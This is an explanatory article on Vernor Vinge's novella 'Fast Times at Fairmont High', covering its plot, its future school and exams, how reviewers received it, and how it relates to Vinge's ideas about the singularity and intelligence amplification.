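# Vernor Vinge's "Fast Times at Fairmont High" and schooling before the singularity

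## What is "Fast Times at Fairmont High", and what happens in it?

"Fast Times at Fairmont High" is a science fiction novella by the American writer Vernor Vinge that Tor first published in 2001. It follows thirteen-year-old Juan Orozco through the opening days of final exams at a school in the hills north of San Diego. People there wear their computers and see the world through them. The title borrows from the film comedy *Fast Times at Ridgemont High*, although Juan and his friends are only in the eighth grade.

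Vinge (1944–2024) was an academic for most of his working life. San Diego State University lists him as professor emeritus of computer science, serving from 1972 to 2000. He had trained as a mathematician and also taught mathematics. When Alex von Thorn asked him in August 2002 how a mathematician becomes a writer, Vinge answered that "the writing worked very well, and the mathematics went sort of well." According to the Locus obituary, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), he won five Hugo Awards, science fiction's best-known prize, including one for *Rainbows End* (2006), the novel that grew out of this novella.

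Outside fiction, people know Vinge mainly for the singularity, his name for the use of technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, after which he thought nobody could predict events. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* credits his 1993 paper "The Coming Technological Singularity" with putting the idea into circulation. Intelligence amplification matters just as much for this story. It means using computers, networks, other people or biology to raise people's mental abilities, rather than building a separate artificial mind. Fairmont's pupils live with a great deal of intelligence amplification, but as far as they know, the singularity hasn't happened.

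The novella was the only new piece in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*. It narrowly reached the Hugo ballot with 40 nominations, the fewest of the five novella finalists and 15 behind Andy Duncan's "The Chief Designer", according to the Hugo Awards' *2002 Hugo Statistics* (2019), but it won. ConJosé's *2002 Hugo Award & Campbell Award Winners Announced* (2002) dates the ceremony to 1 September 2002, at that year's World Science Fiction Convention in San Jose. Vinge was the convention's writer guest of honour, which may have helped with some voters. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *The Hard SF Renaissance* lists the story in the large anthology of that name, which David G. Hartwell and Kathryn Cramer edited for Tor in 2002. Claudia de Bella later translated it into Spanish for Vinge's *El monstruo de las galletas* (2003), a volume named after another of his prize-winning novellas.

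### The date and the technology

Vinge never states the year. In *Vinge's Fast Times*, the programmer Hal Finney (2002) put the action in the late 2020s by counting generations. He reasoned that Juan's grandfather grew up in the 1980s, so his father would have grown up in the 2000s, and Juan is about fourteen. But in the story, the grandfather was an illegal immigrant living in cardboard shacks in the canyons in the 1980s, so he may already have been an adult. Other details fit Finney's estimate better. The children dig out some military goggles that they regard as antiques, and Juan identifies them from a reference book on sensors dated 2005. A setting in the 2020s seems safe, though it's less certain that it's the end of the decade.

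Almost everything in the plot depends on how the wearables work. Finney points out that Vinge uses neither that word nor "augmented reality". Juan's contact lenses lay computer images over his ordinary view. The computing happens in his clothes, which draw the graphics, store his data and exchange signals with other people's clothes by radio and weak lasers. Practised users control the system with small movements that outsiders barely notice. Adults are clumsier and drum their fingers on their belts.

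Clothes and lenses would be of limited use outdoors without the network nodes, thumb-sized devices scattered over lawns, rocks and roadsides. The school's front lawn alone has 247. Each node relays data to its neighbours and fixes positions precisely, so that an image can stay put on a real object, or move past it convincingly, while the wearer turns his head. When Juan cycles home, a friend in Chicago accompanies him as a figure on a flying carpet, which casts a correct shadow on the gravel. When Juan rides into an older district with few nodes, the friend's link fails to pass from one node to the next, and the carpet flickers out, leaving only a voice. Fog has a similar effect because it scatters the lasers. The nodes also break or wear out, leaving toxic metal litter.

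Images can be private, or several people can agree to see the same overlay, which is called consensus imagery. At a school assembly the principal, Mr. Alcalde, calls for it, and everyone sees the hall's lighting change. His version also removes the cosmetic touches and false clothes that pupils might otherwise add to themselves. The pupils sneak in graffiti and a two-headed ghost that dances behind him. Finney gives the example of a householder who wants a mint-green house and can enter the colour in a public database instead of painting. Anyone can switch the overlays off. Juan sometimes does, and then sees the wooden buildings of an old riding stable instead of the school's ornate towers.

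The same equipment lets pupils attend class remotely. A remote pupil appears as an image that can sit in a chair, talk and raise a hand, and it looks like anyone else to classmates until they walk through it. They can't be sure from the face and voice who is controlling the image. During the assembly, a girl called Patsy Washington stands up and harangues the principal in a way quite unlike her, and Juan concludes that her father has taken over her image. When her father finishes, Patsy gets it back and sits down, mortified.

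### The plot

Once a week, Juan secretly takes a small blue pill, made to order, that gives him an exceptional memory. He can hold large blocks of data in his head, tag them, and feed the tags back to his clothes, which makes him very quick with unfamiliar software. As a side effect, his mind sometimes goes blank for a moment and he cannot recall his own name. He takes the risk because he is determined to be more adaptable than his father, Luis Orozco, who spent three years learning a programming system called Regna 5, got perhaps two years' pay out of it before it became obsolete, and now drifts around the kitchen watching soap operas.

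The pills came through Bertie Todd, the friend on the flying carpet. Bertie is poor at abstract problems but brilliant at finding people who can solve them. He also bullies Juan, refusing to speak to him for days whenever Juan crosses him. Fairmont has set two team exams. Bertie agrees to have Juan on his team for the unlimited exam, which allows any legal resource, and their project is a network node that rots away harmlessly. For the local exam, which forbids contact with the global network, he pushes Juan to team up with Miriam "Miri" Gu, a classmate neither of them gets on with. Bertie has also posed online as a sweet old lady and prompted one of Miri's friends to dare her to approach Juan.

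Miri is rich, domineering and suspicious. She tells Juan that she will abandon the project and take a failing mark if Bertie has any part in it. At her front door she destroys several tiny devices on Juan's clothing, and he realises that somebody has been using him to spy. She has a good idea for the exam, based on her belief that a film company, Foxwarner, is secretly planting the opening of its summer entertainment in Torrey Pines, a coastal park with no network of its own. Her evidence is a pattern of unexplained closures, small changes in the vegetation and in the habits of bats and owls, and a visit by two famous biologists who she thinks are advising the company. Studios in this world hide such things for the public to find, and whoever finds one first gets a say in the script.

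Her parents, one of them a part-time lieutenant colonel in the Marines, insist on a chaperone. They send her grandfather William, a former English professor whom Juan has mistaken for an idiot older brother. William had Alzheimer's disease, and the treatment that is regrowing his nervous system has left him with young-looking skin, jerky movements and an altered personality. He has enrolled at Fairmont as a pupil and fumbles with technology the children find easy, but only he remembers to bring jackets.

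As the three arrive at the park, a parcel drops from the sky on little jets. William stumbles and crushes the box, but the bag inside survives. It holds brown, foul-smelling pellets, the first working batch of biodegradable nodes. Bertie's image appears for two minutes to suggest that Juan test them that night. Miri is furious. Juan pockets the bag, and William gets it past a park ranger by calling it energy food.

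They climb down a narrow canyon in thick fog, wearing the Marine goggles and carrying a ground-penetrating radar. Juan drops pellets along the trail and finds that Bertie has left out the start-up command and the key to the video format, evidently so they will have to call him for help. Juan works out both. The pills help him get the second in fifteen seconds, and Miri, who thinks nobody can work that fast, accuses him of secretly contacting Bertie.

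Mice come out to look at one of the pellets and roll it away into the rock. The radar shows a web of small tunnels. Juan combines its echoes with the signals from other pellets to build a picture of the inside of a mouse, including its bones, and the splinter it grips in one paw. Miri accuses him again, and this time William asks him, quite kindly, whether he is on a drug. Miri first raises her hands to hush them both, in case the film company is recording. Juan confesses that he showed Bertie his medical data after failing an exam. Bertie passed it round as an anonymous challenge, and a tailored drug came back. The drug might work on one person in a thousand, so Juan reasons that Bertie could not have picked him out in advance. Miri lets him work out for himself that Bertie may instead hand out drugs to a great many casual friends and become close to the few on whom they work.

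Meanwhile the mice have carried a pellet into a chamber, and it sends back a picture. Dozens of white mice sit in rows around a fire, with three larger ones in the middle, one of them holding what looks like a spear. Later the mice seem to realise that the gifts are a threat. They put out the fire and start pushing the pellets out of the tunnels. William, who has mended the parcel box, catches four mice in it as they burst from a hole. Miri is delighted to have physical evidence. But William apologises to her and throws the box into the air, and it flies off towards its depot in the remote east of the county, where the mice might escape.

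On the climb back, the three agree to keep quiet about certain things, whatever really happened. Bertie follows Juan home, wheedling and demanding. When Juan will give him only the engineering data, Bertie throws him off the unlimited team and cuts contact. Juan expects to be miserable but sleeps well, and wakes to a dozen messages, mostly from Bertie, that he feels no need to answer. In that morning's exam, the pupils have to master an obsolete trade, which turns out to be Regna 5. Juan reads the manuals for a couple of hours, does the exercise and leaves by noon with full marks. The story ends there, and Vinge does not mention the pills in the scene or say what Luis Orozco thinks of it.

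### What Vinge leaves open

The reader never learns whether the mice are real. William thinks they escaped from a nearby biology laboratory, with a small advantage over ordinary mice that could be enough to change the world. The picture of the animal's insides supports him by ruling out a mechanical puppet, as does the absence of hidden recording equipment. Miri thinks the scene was staged, because real animals that had just become intelligent would hardly arrange themselves like a town meeting on a film poster. The next morning a film crew cancels its bookings with Juan's mother, who guides visitors around the county, and that fits Miri's theory. But Foxwarner has announced nothing. Miri tells her grandfather that if she is wrong, they have done something terrible. She had given the company until dinner to own up, and Vinge ends the story at midday.

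The story also never settles what Bertie really is. In the car, Miri remarks that nobody knows what he is really like, and Juan admits that he has never met him in the flesh. The two children run through the film clichés, in which Bertie would be a brain in a bottle under a military base, an old Chinese weapons program that has become conscious, or the global network itself, conscious and malevolent. They are joking, but Bertie's habit of turning up everywhere at once, under several identities, makes the idea somewhat plausible. He also stops smiling when Juan invites him to San Diego. On the other hand, Juan once spent most of a week as a remote guest at Bertie's home and met his parents, which he thinks would be almost impossible to fake, and the principal has arranged for Bertie to sit his local exam in person at a school in Illinois. William says that Bertie may be pestering Miri for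 a reason so fantastic that neither child has imagined it. He seems to mean that Bertie likes her, which would make him a fairly ordinary thirteen-year-old.

### How reviewers took it

Critics have mostly admired the setting and tolerated the story. Finney called the technology fascinating and entirely believable, but doubted that it could make children as capable as Vinge makes them. He was unimpressed by the plot and thought the children spent too long wandering in the fog on the way to an unlikely discovery. Rob Zak, in *Review of Fast Times at Fairmont High by Vernor Vinge*, reviewed the 2013 audiobook for the site SFFaudio. He also found the technology interesting but enjoyed very little else. Publishers Weekly's *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* described the novella only as "pop culture–weighted" and called the collection as a whole rich in ideas but often weak on character.

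Speculiction's *Review of Fast Times at Fairmont High by Vernor Vinge* (2014), a blog review, is the most specific about what goes wrong. It praises the opening and the picture of a future classroom, then asks why Vinge drops the tensions set up there in favour of dung pellets and clever rodents. The complaint is fair about tone but weaker about structure, because the mice, like Juan, have a slight artificial edge of doubtful origin. When William talks about what such an edge can do, Juan understands that William no longer means only the mice. The fog also matters to the plot, because it cuts the children off from everyone who might be listening, and Juan could hardly have confessed anywhere else.

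The critics' objection to the ending is hard to answer, because the story leaves both mysteries and the friendship with Bertie unresolved. Anthony Garcia (2002), in *New Vernor Vinge collection includes a new story*, recommended the book to other Vinge readers but thought the novella looked like an early draft of the opening of a novel.

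## How does Fairmont teach and examine its pupils?

Vinge shows hardly any lessons, so readers have to infer how Fairmont teaches from its exams and the principal's speech at the opening assembly. Mr. Alcalde tells the eighth grade that the world is changing fast and that the school has to remake itself every semester. He says its main job is to teach children how to learn, ask questions and adapt, without losing their moral bearings. Juan has heard this before and barely listens. The school motto is a promise to try hard not to become obsolete, which the pupils assume applies mainly to the teachers.

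Fairmont seems to mark pupils on adaptability, since failing at it led Juan to the pills. In maths, Ms. Wilson has lectured at length on heuristics (rules of thumb for attacking a problem) and on symbolic software (which works with formulas as well as numbers). The school also brings in outside experts and technology for the individual exams, and it revises the exams at short notice depending on what it can get.

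### The exams

The week begins on Monday morning with Ms. Wilson's maths exam. Most of its ten questions are harder than those in the Putnam competition, an annual contest for university students. Pupils work alone and can use their software, but they can't look anything up outside the classroom. Wellesley College's *30 Students Take on Notoriously Difficult Six-Hour Math Exam* (2014) gives the Putnam's format as twelve questions in six hours and its median score as zero. Yet Juan, an average pupil at Fairmont, gets only four of his ten questions wrong, and two pupils get everything right. Ms. Wilson is so pleased with the overall results that the rest of the week's timetable needs only small changes.

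Finney (2002) didn't believe this, and in a second message to the same mailing list he challenged readers to find a single question in the 2000 Putnam paper that a substantial fraction of a junior high class could plausibly answer. He would allow the class internet access, advanced mathematical software and a lifetime's practice with both, which is more than Ms. Wilson allows. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Vinge's Fast Times*, had already told him that the children's lead over adults sounded reasonable. Yudkowsky expected wearables to become almost an extension of the senses and limbs by the late 2020s, and thought that children who started using them while their brains were most adaptable would outdo adults who started late.

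That would explain why Juan is so quick with unfamiliar equipment, but not how he solves the problems. He would need the software to do much of the mathematics, and Vinge never says how much. If it does most of it, the exam measures how well a pupil can direct the software, which may be what Ms. Wilson wants to know.

The vocational exam, which most pupils hate, is on Tuesday morning. The teachers choose an obsolete occupation, and everyone has a few hours to learn it, again alone and without searching outside the room. This time it is Regna 5, the system that Juan's father, Luis Orozco, once learned. The school wants to see how fast pupils learn, and few of them will already know an obsolete trade. Luis's career is a good reason to test this. After a couple of hours with the manuals, Juan gets through one exercise, on linking the systems of different companies, but that doesn't show he could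 have held his father's old job.

The two team exams run alongside everything else. Some parents wanted more group work, but the teachers think thirteen-year-olds should do a few things well. Since the unlimited exam allows any legal resource, Mr. Alcalde warns the pupils that the school expects exceptionally good results. To pass, a team has to bring in three times the tuition fee for each member, so a pair like Bertie and Juan would need six fees. (Bertie's parents pay much more than the others for his remote place, and Vinge doesn't say which fee would count for him.) Most pupils don't have enough money to simply buy a pass, but the rule doesn't stop a rich family from doing so, and some might be willing to.

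Outside helpers presumably don't raise what the examiners expect of a team. Bertie draws on a group in Siberia, idea markets in India and a laboratory at MIT, where he is part of a committee posing as a single graduate student, but he thinks he and Juan may be the only people from Fairmont on the project.

For the local exam, team members must work together in the same place. They can set up a small network among themselves, but can contact the global one only in an emergency. They are not allowed to tell their parents what the project is. When Bertie asks for a limited link from Chicago, the principal turns him down and sends him to the school in Illinois, whose students are seventeen and eighteen. Part of the mark depends on cooperating face to face with someone very different from oneself. The school's board also hopes that the projects will make Fairmont look like a good neighbour.

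Miri exploits the rule about difference. She tells Juan that they have less in common than any other pair in the grade, that the school likes such teams, and that he need only sit in the passenger seat and follow her. Under that plan, they would have earned marks for cooperation without cooperating. She doesn't need his abilities until they are in the canyon, where she can't ask anyone else. William is allowed to come because, as he points out, a chaperone isn't a team member, yet he finds the entrance to the mice's tunnels, which both children have missed.

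The unassisted skills test, which the pupils call the naked exam, is separate from the local exam, although Speculiction describes the two as one "naked" project done without the web. In the canyon, Juan and Miri still have their wearables, their stored maps and the Marine equipment. In the naked exam they would have no computers. The teachers will pick a safe place for it, perhaps an Amish village or an out-of-date suburb. The story ends before anyone takes it.

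| Exam | Team exam? | Own computers? | Global network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | No | Yes | No |
| Vocational | No | Yes | No |
| Unlimited | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naked (unassisted skills) | No | No | No |

Pupils also take exams in language and visual communication, but Vinge only mentions these in passing.

### The argument at the assembly

At the assembly, a father takes over Patsy Washington's image to attack the naked exam. He says the pupils have lived surrounded by civilization all their lives and are excellent at using it, but the school's theorists want to strip it away and put them at risk. Next, he says, they'll be learning to chip stone. Mr. Alcalde replies that Fairmont isn't a survival school and won't put anyone at risk or abandon them in the jungle. But he thinks everyone should be able to get by in reasonable surroundings without networks, or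 even without computers. If graduates can't cope when services fail, he says, the school hasn't educated them properly.

The events of that evening mostly support the principal. People often lose their connections for ordinary reasons, such as fog or a shortage of nodes. In the park, Juan finds being offline almost physically uncomfortable. Some of his stored information about the place is old and he can't fetch anything better, so the team relies on maps that Miri bought the week before. Cheap software would have reminded Juan to bring a jacket, but he has persuaded his mother that it makes stupid mistakes.

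But the children do well in the canyon because the computers in their clothing still work, and a failure that disabled those too would be much rarer. A supervised stay in a safe village also wouldn't show how anyone behaves in a catastrophe. The naked exam makes more sense as a modest precaution. It is one of seven tests, and pupils who can't manage without computers find that out somewhere harmless.

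The father also accuses the school of false advertising. Fairmont boasts in its brochures of teaching modern skills, and the team exams are meant to prove it. He asks how an exam can be collaborative if the pupils spend part of the time without any technology. Mr. Alcalde answers that collaboration doesn't mean everybody working at once. Team members fit the project in among their other activities, as people now do in most jobs. Juan's mother certainly works this way, as most of her guiding jobs last a few seconds or minutes. In an undated interview with John Moravec for Education Futures, Vinge similarly imagined a workplace "scattered in both space and time", where people keep shifting their attention from one thing to another.

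The principal then says that Patsy is free to skip the finals and take her record elsewhere, which ends the discussion but doesn't quite settle it. According to Speculiction, Vinge neither condemns nor supports this kind of classroom. In this scene, though, he seems to lean towards the principal, if only because the father has to embarrass his own daughter to complain.

### Cheating, drugs and what the marks miss

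Bertie dislikes the restricted exams as much as Patsy's father does. Only he and Miri got full marks in maths. Juan knows how bad Bertie is at abstract problems and guesses that he broke the exam's isolation, which can't have been difficult, since he wasn't in the building. Bertie won't admit to it, but he suggests that if he had done it without being caught, that would prove that isolated skills are just academic talk.

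Bertie's cheating in the maths exam would, by itself, prove only that the supervision was poor. But Miri got an identical score, apparently by solving the hard problems herself, whereas Bertie found people who could solve them for him. The only person who vouches for Miri is Bertie, who has been watching her and doesn't think she cheated. Both abilities are worth having, and Bertie can legally show his in the unlimited exam, but nobody can tell from the maths marks which of the two can do maths.

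Drugs create a similar difficulty. Fairmont forbids all piercings, even earrings, and immediately expels pupils for internal ones. Mr. Alcalde, the principal, tells the assembly that pupils must not try to cheat with implants or drugs, however much they dread the unassisted test. Juan thinks the principal looks at him for a moment, and he panics.

Juan's pills are not much use in pure maths, but they are ideal for absorbing a stack of manuals. The vocational exam is meant to test how fast a pupil can learn, but in his case it tests how fast he can learn on a drug that the examiners know nothing about. This may be unfair, but Fairmont can hardly object to artificial memory as such, since it already lets pupils use clothes that hold vastly more data than any brain. It doesn't try to equalise their equipment either. Miri's blouse probably has more computing power than everything Juan owns, and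 she would be barred from using it only in the naked exam.

Safety is a better reason for the ban. Juan knows his pills could damage his brain. If the school tolerated such drugs, other pupils might feel they had to take the same risk to keep up.

Finney had the impression that many of the children cheated, that the adults could rarely catch them, and that the school mostly ignored it. He thought the teachers tolerated it because getting help over the network was a skill the children would rely on all their lives. Some details support his impression. Mr. Alcalde ignores the graffiti at the assembly as long as the pupils pretend not to see it, and the school can do little about a parent who borrows a child's identity.

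But Fairmont punishes pupils severely for identity theft, and it pays for a supervision service during the local exam. Miri notifies the service when her team starts work, and she threatens to have Juan expelled if she catches him contacting Bertie. The supervisors can't watch every trail at once, though. When Bertie's image appears at the park, he points out that they haven't yet listed Juan as off limits, because Juan's exam hasn't technically begun. So the school seems serious about its rules but unable to enforce them. Finney's description fits the unlimited exam better, where getting help isn't cheating.

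### Vinge's advice to real schools

In his Education Futures interview, nearly twenty years after his 1993 paper on the singularity, Vinge discussed what schools should do in the meantime. By Moravec's account, he wanted them to teach children how to learn, which Moravec calls a key theme of the novella, and to replace their monoculture with a variety of ways to teach and evaluate. He also wanted less effort to go into getting the teaching process right, and would have relied more on independent agencies "giving reliable rating information to people who have to judge the results" of spending on education.

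Fairmont takes learning to learn seriously, and the vocational exam tests little else. Its exams are also varied. Bertie does best when he can call on anyone in the world, while Juan does best with an unfamiliar system and a pile of manuals, and a maths paper alone would show little about either of them. The local exam even rewards bringing together people with very different skills, which Vinge also recommended to Moravec. But Vinge thought the network could help a lot with this, and Fairmont forbids its use in the local exam.

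Independent ratings are harder to find in the story. Fairmont's teachers set the exams, and the school has little incentive to look closely at a remote pupil's perfect score because it has a good reputation to protect. An outside agency wouldn't have that conflict of interest. But if it looked only at results, it would also give Bertie full marks, because nobody could tell his answers from Miri's without finding out how he got them. The process Vinge wanted people to worry about less was teaching, so he could still have wanted very strict exams. But his story suggests that strict exams would be difficult to run for pupils who wear networked computers and sometimes aren't in the room.

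The unlimited exam comes closest to his proposal, since people outside the school decide what a project is worth. It is also harder to fake, because the team has to bring in the money. But the money isn't evidence of who did the work. A month before the exams, Bertie had set Juan what looked like an idle puzzle about how electrons move during organic decay, and Juan did the research. When the biodegradable nodes arrive and Bertie mentions their nitrogen compounds, Juan thinks this sounds like his work. Bertie throws him off the team the same night. Bertie now has to bring in three fees instead of six, unless someone else from Fairmont has joined.

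## How does the story fit Vinge's ideas about the singularity and intelligence amplification?

Most of Fairmont's exams test what a pupil can do with the computers in his clothes, and the unlimited exam also lets his team use any experts it can find. Vinge had been thinking about such combinations of people and computers for decades. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that they could lead to greater-than-human intelligence and that most people were overlooking them.

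### The 1993 essay

Vinge wrote "The Coming Technological Singularity" for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He opens by predicting that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

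Vinge's reasoning starts with evolution, where animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine the world and try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such trials at much higher speeds would outpace people as people have outpaced animals. They could also design still better minds, and each step might take less time than the one before. The statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in 1965 and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile. Vinge didn't expect it to be docile and thought it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

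Vinge thought that people's existing ways of predicting events would stop working after the singularity. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he explained how this differs from ordinary technical change. He said somebody could explain the 21st century to a time-travelling Mark Twain in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

Vinge admitted that the singularity might never happen. If single brain cells do far more computing than most researchers believed, computers might stop improving long before they matched a brain. But he thought that if the singularity was possible, it would come, because automation gives such an advantage that anyone who banned it would only let somebody else get there first.

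Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up" with it. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces might link people so closely to computers that the users could reasonably count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human mind.

Vinge thought that people who talked about superhuman intelligence, who usually imagined an AI project, should pay more attention to intelligence amplification, by which he meant mainly computer networks and interfaces. He wrote that its developers mostly didn't recognise it as amplification, but that every improvement in finding or sharing information in some sense makes people more intelligent. Even in 1993, he wrote, somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought amplification was probably much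 easier than pure AI. Human beings already embody solutions to the hardest problems, so building on human abilities should be simpler than working out what people are and then building machines that match them. He didn't want AI research to lose funding, and he expected each field to help the other.

Some of the research projects Vinge proposed look like early versions of things in the story. He wanted computers that people could use while moving around, like the pupils' wearables. He wanted to treat the worldwide Internet as a combined human and machine tool, which is how Bertie approaches the unlimited exam. He also wanted local networks to make teams more effective than their members, with software that kept people's egos out of the work. Juan and Miri have the local network, but they quarrel most of the way down the canyon. He also suggested giving animal embryos access to simulated neural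 structures, which might eventually produce animals with "interesting intellectual abilities". The mice would fit that description if William is right that they escaped from a laboratory.

Vinge had hoped amplification would turn out to be the safer path, but by the end of his discussion he was sure only that people should consider it. One of his informal reviewers had warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person.

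### "Bookworm, Run!"

Vinge had written about amplification long before the essay. In "Bookworm, Run!", which Analog published in March 1966, experimenters give a chimpanzee named Norman Simmons human-level intelligence through surgery and a radio link to a huge database. Norman accidentally gets access to the US government's main database, asks for everything in it, and soon learns that he has committed a serious federal crime. He escapes, uses his new knowledge to identify some Soviet spies, and asks them for help, but the army catches him as he nears the limit of his radio link.

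In a 2003 interview, Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that "Bookworm, Run!" was the first story he sold in the United States. Near the end of the story, he mentions some radical changes that might follow, although he didn't use the word "singularity" in this sense until a panel at an AI conference in 1982. Like Juan, Norman got his advantage from other people, depends on equipment with a limited range, and uses his advantage in ways nobody planned.

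### The four routes in the story

Vinge put something from each of the four routes into the novella, though he developed some much further than others.

| Route in the essay | What appears in the story | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| A computer wakes up | Bertie, in the children's jokes | A hint at most |
| A network and its users wake up | The MIT student who is really a committee | Very effective teamwork, but no sign of a single mind |
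| Interfaces become very close | The wearables | Nearly everyone has them, and children use them best |
| Biology improves the mind | Juan's pills and William's regrown nervous system | A better memory for Juan, a partial recovery for William |

The committee is a good example of the network route. Kistler, the MIT researcher the committee has fooled, leads a group that is stuck on biodegradable nodes. Some people in Siberia have the idea he needs. Bertie passes it on, and within hours Juan has working prototypes. No one in this chain has to be exceptionally clever, but together they move much faster than an ordinary laboratory.

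Vinge took this route seriously outside fiction too. In his interview with von Thorn in August 2002, the week he won the Hugo, he praised Gregory Stock's *Metaman*, which treats humanity and its technology as one superhuman combination. Vinge thought this was one path to a singularity, but that a classical "AI in a box" was still possible. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* (2007), he called the interactions between people, networks, computers and databases the most intriguing recent trend, and guessed that several routes would eventually combine.

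Film companies and their fans have filled the story's network with invented evidence for their plots, and Vinge writes that the hardest part of using it is often telling truth from fantasy. If the network woke up, it would hold some false beliefs as a result.

In later interviews Vinge described another possibility, "digital Gaia", in which the small processors embedded in everyday objects together form a superhuman mind. He told Moravec, in the Education Futures interview, that it would look like animism, the belief that objects have spirits. He told Lightspeed that it was the most alien of the possibilities, and in some ways the one that made him most nervous. The nodes on Fairmont's lawn are the right kind of hardware, but nothing in the story suggests that they have plans of their own. The scenery sometimes seems alive, but when large rocks beside the road turn into trolls on the way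 to Torrey Pines, a group of fantasy fans is probably responsible.

William is a weak example of the biological route, because his doctors are repairing damage and he doesn't end up better off overall. When Miri congratulates him on mending the parcel box, he jokes that he is getting better every day, then corrects himself and says that he is at least different. He once had a gift for words and would give anything to have it back. Juan's pills are a closer match, but they improve only memory, whereas Vinge told Lightspeed magazine that the biological route improves both memory and clear thinking. The pills would also be of little use without Juan's computerized clothes, so his advantage combines biology with an interface.

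### Why Vinge stopped short of the singularity

Vinge had a practical reason to set the story before the singularity. If nobody can understand what comes afterwards, a novelist can't describe it realistically. He told von Thorn that the singularity was "a great burden on science fiction writers", who needed some gimmick to set a scientifically serious story more than fifty years ahead. He had run into this problem early, when he tried to follow "Bookworm, Run!" with a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. John W. Campbell, the editor of Analog, turned it down and said that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

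Vinge described some ways around the problem to Blaschke. A writer can have an enormous disaster set technology back. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge divided the galaxy into zones and made superhuman intelligence impossible in some of them. He had also noticed that other writers kept their stories intelligible by keeping superhuman minds offstage or assuming that none had appeared yet. In "Fast Times" he mostly assumes that none has appeared yet. But if the children's jokes about Bertie were true, he would also be keeping a superhuman mind offstage, since nobody in San Diego has met Bertie in person.

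Vinge also thought the period before the singularity mattered more to people now. He told Moravec that "we have to get through it", and that it was humanity's chance to make things turn out safely and happily. According to Education Futures, he considered it impractical to discuss education after the singularity. He said this about a decade after the novella, so it doesn't prove what he had in mind when he wrote it, but he had made a similar point in a 1993 essay. There he compares the singularity to an avalanche. Small things can set one off, and people are free to choose the starting conditions, but they may not know which nudge is right.

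William faces something like this when he sets the mice free. Neither he nor Miri can tell whether freeing them was kind or disastrous, and they have no time to find out.

### Has the singularity already happened?

Readers don't entirely agree about how this world relates to the singularity. Mike Godwin's introduction to the Reason interview described humanity in *Rainbows End*, a novel set in the same world, as on the brink of either transformation or destruction. A commenter on the physicist Chad Orzel's blog in 2008 didn't really count the novel as singularity fiction.

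One could argue that the singularity has already arrived at Fairmont. One of Vinge's four routes requires only that people with very good interfaces "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". An examiner from 1993 who saw only Juan's maths answers might well think he was superhuman.

But in 1993 Vinge thought that a PhD with a workstation could already ace any intelligence test, and he still put the singularity in the future, so he evidently required more than high scores. He also distinguished between a mind that merely thinks faster and one that is better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. Juan mostly gains speed, and only at some tasks. The story also shows no runaway growth in intelligence. Fairmont remakes itself every semester, which is quick for a school but would probably be slow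 for a superhuman mind. Mark Twain could probably follow most of what happens there after a day or two of explanation.

The singularity may, however, look different to different people. Another commenter on Orzel's blog recalled a panel at Westercon, a science fiction convention, where Vinge called it observer-dependent. Ordinary humans would find the world quickly becoming incomprehensible, while minds improving along with it might notice only a gentle transition. This report is second-hand, but Vinge told Lightspeed something similar. He said a friend in robotics, who intended to keep up, had objected that the future wouldn't be unintelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence".

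Juan's father, Luis Orozco, clearly isn't keeping up, and much of the working world is already out of his reach. Still, he is closer to Twain than to the goldfish, because he could understand whatever replaced Regna 5 if he had the time and the will to study it. His trouble is that by then something else would have replaced that as well. So it makes more sense to place the story before the singularity, though perhaps not long before.

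### Could better tools make children this capable?

Finney (2002) found the wearables believable but not the children's abilities, because he didn't see how networks and displays could make them so much more capable. The pills didn't persuade him, since they had no basis in existing science. Most of the pupils also didn't take them, yet the school expected everybody to master the same skills.

His last point is correct, and Vinge seems to have anticipated it. Juan credits his maths result to Ms. Wilson's lectures, not the pills, and thinks that with the right practice and good software, ordinary children have a good chance at very hard problems. He suspects only once that other pupils may be taking something. Annette, the friend who dares Miri to approach him, can call up and arrange old film clips as easily as she talks, and he briefly wonders whether there are other kinds of blue pill.

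Practice and software explain a good deal of what happens in the canyon. When the children see the mice's fire, Miri objects that real animals would die of carbon monoxide poisoning in such a small space. Juan works out the ventilation from the radar pictures and says that the mice are safe. He tells her that the computer in her expensive blouse could have done the calculation in an instant. She answers that she would have needed five minutes just to set up the problem. The human skill is turning a confusing situation into a problem that a computer can solve. People can plausibly get much better at that, especially if they start young. When Juan was five, he and his father spent several days arranging toy network nodes around the house, and he still has a feel for such networks that some adults lack.

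The maths exam is harder to explain this way. Most of the work in solving a problem as hard as a Putnam question is usually finding the key idea, and Vinge doesn't say how practice could make average thirteen-year-olds so inventive. If the software finds the ideas instead, the machines in this world are closer to becoming intelligent in their own right than anyone at Fairmont seems to notice.

In the story, the medical data behind the pills came from a study in which Juan's mother had enrolled the family. But Vinge doesn't explain how a chemical could improve anyone's memory so much, so Finney's complaint is still valid.

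### Growing obsolete

Finney also thought Vinge had turned society upside down. Competence seems to fall with age, the adults are helpless compared with the thirteen-year-olds, and the thirteen-year-olds are afraid of the fifth-graders. Garcia noticed the same age gap in skill with interfaces, and found it amusingly foreshadowed in an online chat between Vinge and Yudkowsky. However, the story gives little evidence that the older children fear the younger ones. After the assembly, the eighth-graders carefully avoid the grounds near the elementary school, but this may be partly a joke about playground rank.

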